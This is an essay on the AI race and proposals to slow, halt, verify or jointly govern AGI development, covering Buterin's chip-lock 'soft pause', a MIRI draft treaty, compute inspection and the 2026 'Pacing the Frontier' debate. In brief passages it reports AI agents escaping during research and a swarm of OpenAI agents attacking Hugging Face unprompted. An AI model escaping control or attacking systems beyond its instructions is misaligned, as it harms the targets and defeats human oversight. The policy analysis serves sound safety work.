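The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on AI's benefits. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because states may misjudge each other during a long, uncertain approach to AGI. Her argument allows that rivalry is dangerous, but she denies that going slowly makes it less so.

Whether speed reduces the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. If reaching AGI takes ten years and each year carries a 1 per cent chance of war, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. Reaching AGI in four years lowers the total to 7.8 per cent if the faster pace doubles the yearly risk, but raises it to 11.5 per cent if the faster pace triples it.

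There are good reasons to think haste would add a lot of risk. A faster race tempts developers to cut corners. It can also shift power more suddenly, and in James Fearon's model of preventive war, a rival that would accept a gradual shift may attack to avoid a sudden one. The calculation also assumes that the world is safer once AGI arrives, but people who fear many holders of AGI dispute this.

Openness may matter more than speed. Satellites ended the mistaken American fear of a missile gap, which building missiles faster had done nothing to correct. States could therefore try to reveal more about their AI projects without speeding them up. Someone who agrees with Kreps could reply that openness doesn't last in a slow race, because governments have time to take over the leading projects and make them secret.

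### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, wants many people to hold powerful AI, but he doesn't think this is safe enough by itself. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he worries that a world where many AIs of similar strength keep one another in check would be unstable. His worry comes from years of trying to stop any one group from dominating Ethereum.

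He therefore proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers. If defence is easy, small groups can stay independent without a powerful protector. Buterin thus accepts that AI could favour attackers, but denies that people have to leave it that way. He divides defence into four areas:

| Area | What it protects against | Examples |
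|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Armies, disasters and the loss of infrastructure | Local power supplies, satellite internet |
| Small-scale physical defence | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, wastewater testing, faster vaccines |
| Cyber defence | Hacking and theft | Software with mathematical proofs of correctness, secure hardware, cryptography |
| Information defence | Deception and manipulation | User-written notes on misleading posts, prediction markets |

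Some defences, such as a shield against nuclear missiles, can make war more likely because their owner no longer fears retaliation. Most of Buterin's examples don't have this problem. A country whose buildings filter out viruses threatens nobody, and it loses nothing by helping its rivals install the same filters.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. A company can release a new model within months, while buildings last for decades. If builders fitted filters to 5 per cent of buildings each year, half would still be unprotected after ten years. Some of these defences are also hard to make money from, because clean air and early pandemic warnings benefit people who haven't paid for them. Governments or donors would have to provide much of the money.

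In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready if superintelligence is only a few years away, and he considers two ways of slowing dangerous AI. He would start with legal liability, so that people who use, deploy or develop AI pay for the harm it causes. Liability encourages care without making developers get permission to build AI. But it works poorly against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

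If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would favour a "soft pause". Governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, and would do so if near-superintelligent AI showed signs of causing catastrophic damage. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would contain a lock that needed fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running.

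An accelerationist like Andreessen would object that this gives three organisations the power to shut down much of the world's economy. Buterin's design limits how they could abuse that power, since they could not single out an enemy, but they could still threaten to stop everyone. The plan also doesn't cover chips already sold without locks, and it fails if a major producer refuses to install them. Buterin accepts these difficulties in order to have a way to slow AI development. He thinks the world could achieve as much in a year or two of treating the danger as an emergency as in a century of complacent work.

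## Slowing down or building jointly

Buterin wants governments to prepare a brake on AI but use it only in an emergency. Others who fear a race between AI powers want to restrain AI sooner, without letting one country win. Some want an international halt, some a slower pace, and some a single project that rival countries run together. Each plan requires rivals to hold back, and a country is unlikely to do so for long unless it can check that the others are too.

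### An international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On this view, the number of AI powers hardly matters, because nobody would control the superintelligence.

Someone who fears rivalry between the owners of obedient AI can support the same halt, but might disagree about when to end it. Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to last until people learn how to make superintelligence safe. Someone who fears rivalry would also want the rivals to settle how they will share or limit the power superintelligence brings.

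In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people signed the letter.

A letter doesn't have to explain how to enforce a ban. MIRI's researchers try to do so in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its main steps are:

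1. The United States and China lead a coalition whose members ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, by Epoch AI's estimate.
2. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, has to keep the chips where inspectors can monitor them.
3. Members track the production and sale of new chips.
4. They restrict research that would make advanced AI possible with less computing power.
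5. They act against any country that tries to build superintelligence anyway, if necessary by disabling its project.

The limits on chips and training fit together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would need

10^24 / (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years, to reach the limit. Ten thousand hidden chips would need three days.

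The treaty restricts research because its limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after five years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. The restriction on research is also the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since people can think of better methods without a data centre, and many scientists would object to a ban on publishing them.

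Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI says governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment. OpenAI's agents escaped during research in 2026, which supports him on this point.

One objection is that a halt rewards whoever breaks it. If everyone else has stopped, a secret project can get ahead without moving fast, but it still needs time. If it takes three years, and inspectors, spies and defectors together have a 50 per cent chance of finding it each year, it has a 12.5 per cent chance of staying hidden. If getting caught ends the project, a penalty worth more than a seventh of the prize makes the expected loss greater than the expected gain. A government that expected the prize to be control of the world might still try.

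A halt could also end badly. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the first project after a ten-year halt could buy 32 times as much for the same money as the last project before it. AI might then improve very suddenly, and in James Fearon's model, a shift in power is most likely to cause a preventive war when it is sudden. Supporters of a halt can answer that the treaty would also let governments limit the number of new chips. That would reduce the jump, but it would seriously burden everyone who uses those chips for something else.

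### What inspectors would have to see

| What inspectors check | What they could learn | What might escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales | How many advanced chips exist and who owns them | Smuggled chips, or chips sold before the agreement |
| Data centres | Where large numbers of chips are running | Chips spread over many small sites, or sites closed to inspectors |
| Training runs | Whether the chips are training a forbidden model | Forbidden work that looks like permitted work |
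| Staff and records | What a developer plans and whether it follows its own rules | A separate project that the staff know nothing about |

Inspectors can check a large data centre by sampling its chips. If a developer misuses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip, provided each examination is reliable. For these examinations, Yonadav Shavit proposes in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally store a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the training to see whether the copies match the developer's account.

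But inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors had located 99 per cent of them, the remaining 100,000 would be more than enough for a large secret project. Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they may not know who is using it. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies can remotely rent advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

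A halt is easier to verify than a slower pace, because any large training run would violate a halt. Under an agreed speed limit, inspectors would have to tell permitted training from training that went too far. They would also have to monitor how finished models are used, because a company could switch chips from answering customers' questions to running thousands of AIs doing research, and the data centre would look the same from outside. So a speed limit probably requires inspectors inside the companies.

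### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324.

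In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives their reasoning that no company or country can slow development alone. The blogger thezvi adds in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it will be too late if nobody lays the groundwork in advance.

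Governments can already delay a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. But in both cases one government was restricting its own companies, and the restrictions limited access to finished models.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet.

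Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the accelerationist objection that delay achieves nothing by itself, as long as companies use the time for safety work.

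He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify them.

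Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally awkward because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. New laws take time to pass, so Amodei wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett suggest a scheme that shows what such an agreement might contain. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause similar work too. All of them would resume only when they had adequate precautions. If everyone paused, no developer would fall behind by reporting a danger, but a company that expects its rivals to ignore the warning has a reason to test its models less thoroughly.

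Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this didn't commit him to any policy. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give defenders more time but would not stop an intelligence explosion inside a company. Mark Zuckerberg had argued in August that the United States could lose its lead if it delayed by even a month.

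President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied indirectly that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may improve itself, and a slower pace overall. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. At the end of that month, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks.

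The evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies aren't giving them the full access they promised, to protect trade secrets. He also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country took part, since someone who opposes a pause only for fear of China would support one that China had verifiably joined.

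### Whether a slower pace fits with an American lead

Amodei wants to slow AI development and also wants democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible". He argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. He would therefore protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from China and by stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models without permission, a practice known as distillation.

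David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the United States has no room to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the country is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". He would have a point if China's progress didn't depend on America's. In that case, if the American lead were seven months and American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months of progress while China made twelve, and the lead would shrink to one month.

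But Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts their lag at six or seven months and estimates it would be 13 or 14 if they couldn't follow. If having less to copy slowed them to three-quarters of their usual speed, the lead in the example would fall only to four months.

American companies also have a cushion in computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should be worth a lead of 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each is worth the same, each adds just over three months. Distillation halves the actual lead to about six and a half months, so American companies could give up half their computing power and still be about three months ahead.

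ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer could preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. But this delay would do the least to reduce the danger Amodei describes, since American companies would keep improving their models in private. It would also make their progress harder for China to see.

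The United States could slow down moderately and keep its lead for a while, but it is harder to combine that lead with Amodei's third step, cooperation with China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. The policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act and tempt it to attack first.

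The Cold War shows that a country can contain a rival and still make agreements with it. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for four decades while signing several arms treaties with it. But the Soviet Union agreed to limit its missile launchers in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States. China has less reason to accept a limit that leaves it permanently behind, unless it fears the race itself or gets something in return, such as chips. Amodei would keep the chip controls, so he would have to offer China something else.

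### The US-Chinese dialogue

In late September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would take place by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue".

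Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its technology controls. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any global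 regulation that could restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The two governments have therefore begun to reduce the risk of accidental war before anyone is known to have AGI, whereas Washington and Moscow had no hotline until long after both had nuclear weapons. But nothing they have announced limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's data centres. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered the AI's advice or simply approved it.

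### One joint project

Instead of stopping, rivals could build AGI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world with permission to develop the most advanced AI. To set up something like it, governments would have to:

1. stop the most advanced work everywhere else
2. pool chips, money and researchers in secure laboratories where each member can see what the others are doing
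3. agree who decides when to build a more powerful system and who may use it
4. share the benefits in a way that leaves no member better off on its own

A joint project therefore needs the same inspections as a halt, plus an agreement about power. In return, members would get AI's benefits and could spend as long as they wanted on safety. Equal shares would also remove the reward for going first, which eliminates the suicide region in Tan's model.

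Governments tried something similar with nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. The United States and China could easily reach a similar deadlock, if the country that was ahead wouldn't share its lead until inspections began and the other wouldn't admit inspectors before it had a share. They might do better with small steps, so that neither has to trust the other with much at once.

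The two countries do work together on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, along with the European Union, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it to Ronald Reagan in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and they now expect research to begin in 2034. This shows that rivals can share a difficult project for decades. But no member could expect ITER to bring it military dominance, and an AGI project that took even half as long would finish too late if AGI was only a few years away.

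The most serious objection is that a joint project would itself be a monopoly, with all the dangers of a single AI power. If Washington and Beijing each had a veto, neither could turn the AI against the other, but they could agree to use it against everyone else. More vetoes would make abuse harder and emergencies more dangerous. Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance of blocking a harmful use and a 90 per cent chance of approving a necessary one:

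| Members with a veto | Chance of blocking a harmful use | Chance of approving a necessary use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 97% | 59% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 35% |

The joint project could also break up. Its members would then leave with the same knowledge at the same time and become separate AI powers, with very similar abilities and a new dispute between them.

### What experts and the public want

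The petitions show that many people want to slow or stop AI. Surveys give a better idea of how common that opinion is, because the people who signed the petitions chose themselves.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, about 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so the question left out the fear that a rival would keep going.

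The American public seems more cautious. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 adults found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, and people may answer differently when a question mentions a ban's drawbacks.

In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, half of the respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements. Only 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. But the more popular option assumed that the United States could restrain every other country, a much more attractive prospect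 than slowing down while China continues.

All three surveys were done before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. None of them tests whether people who expect catastrophe from several AI powers are more likely to favour racing, slowing down or stopping. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people how dangerous they think several AI powers would be, how dangerous one would be, and what they would want their country to do if its rivals held back and if they didn't.
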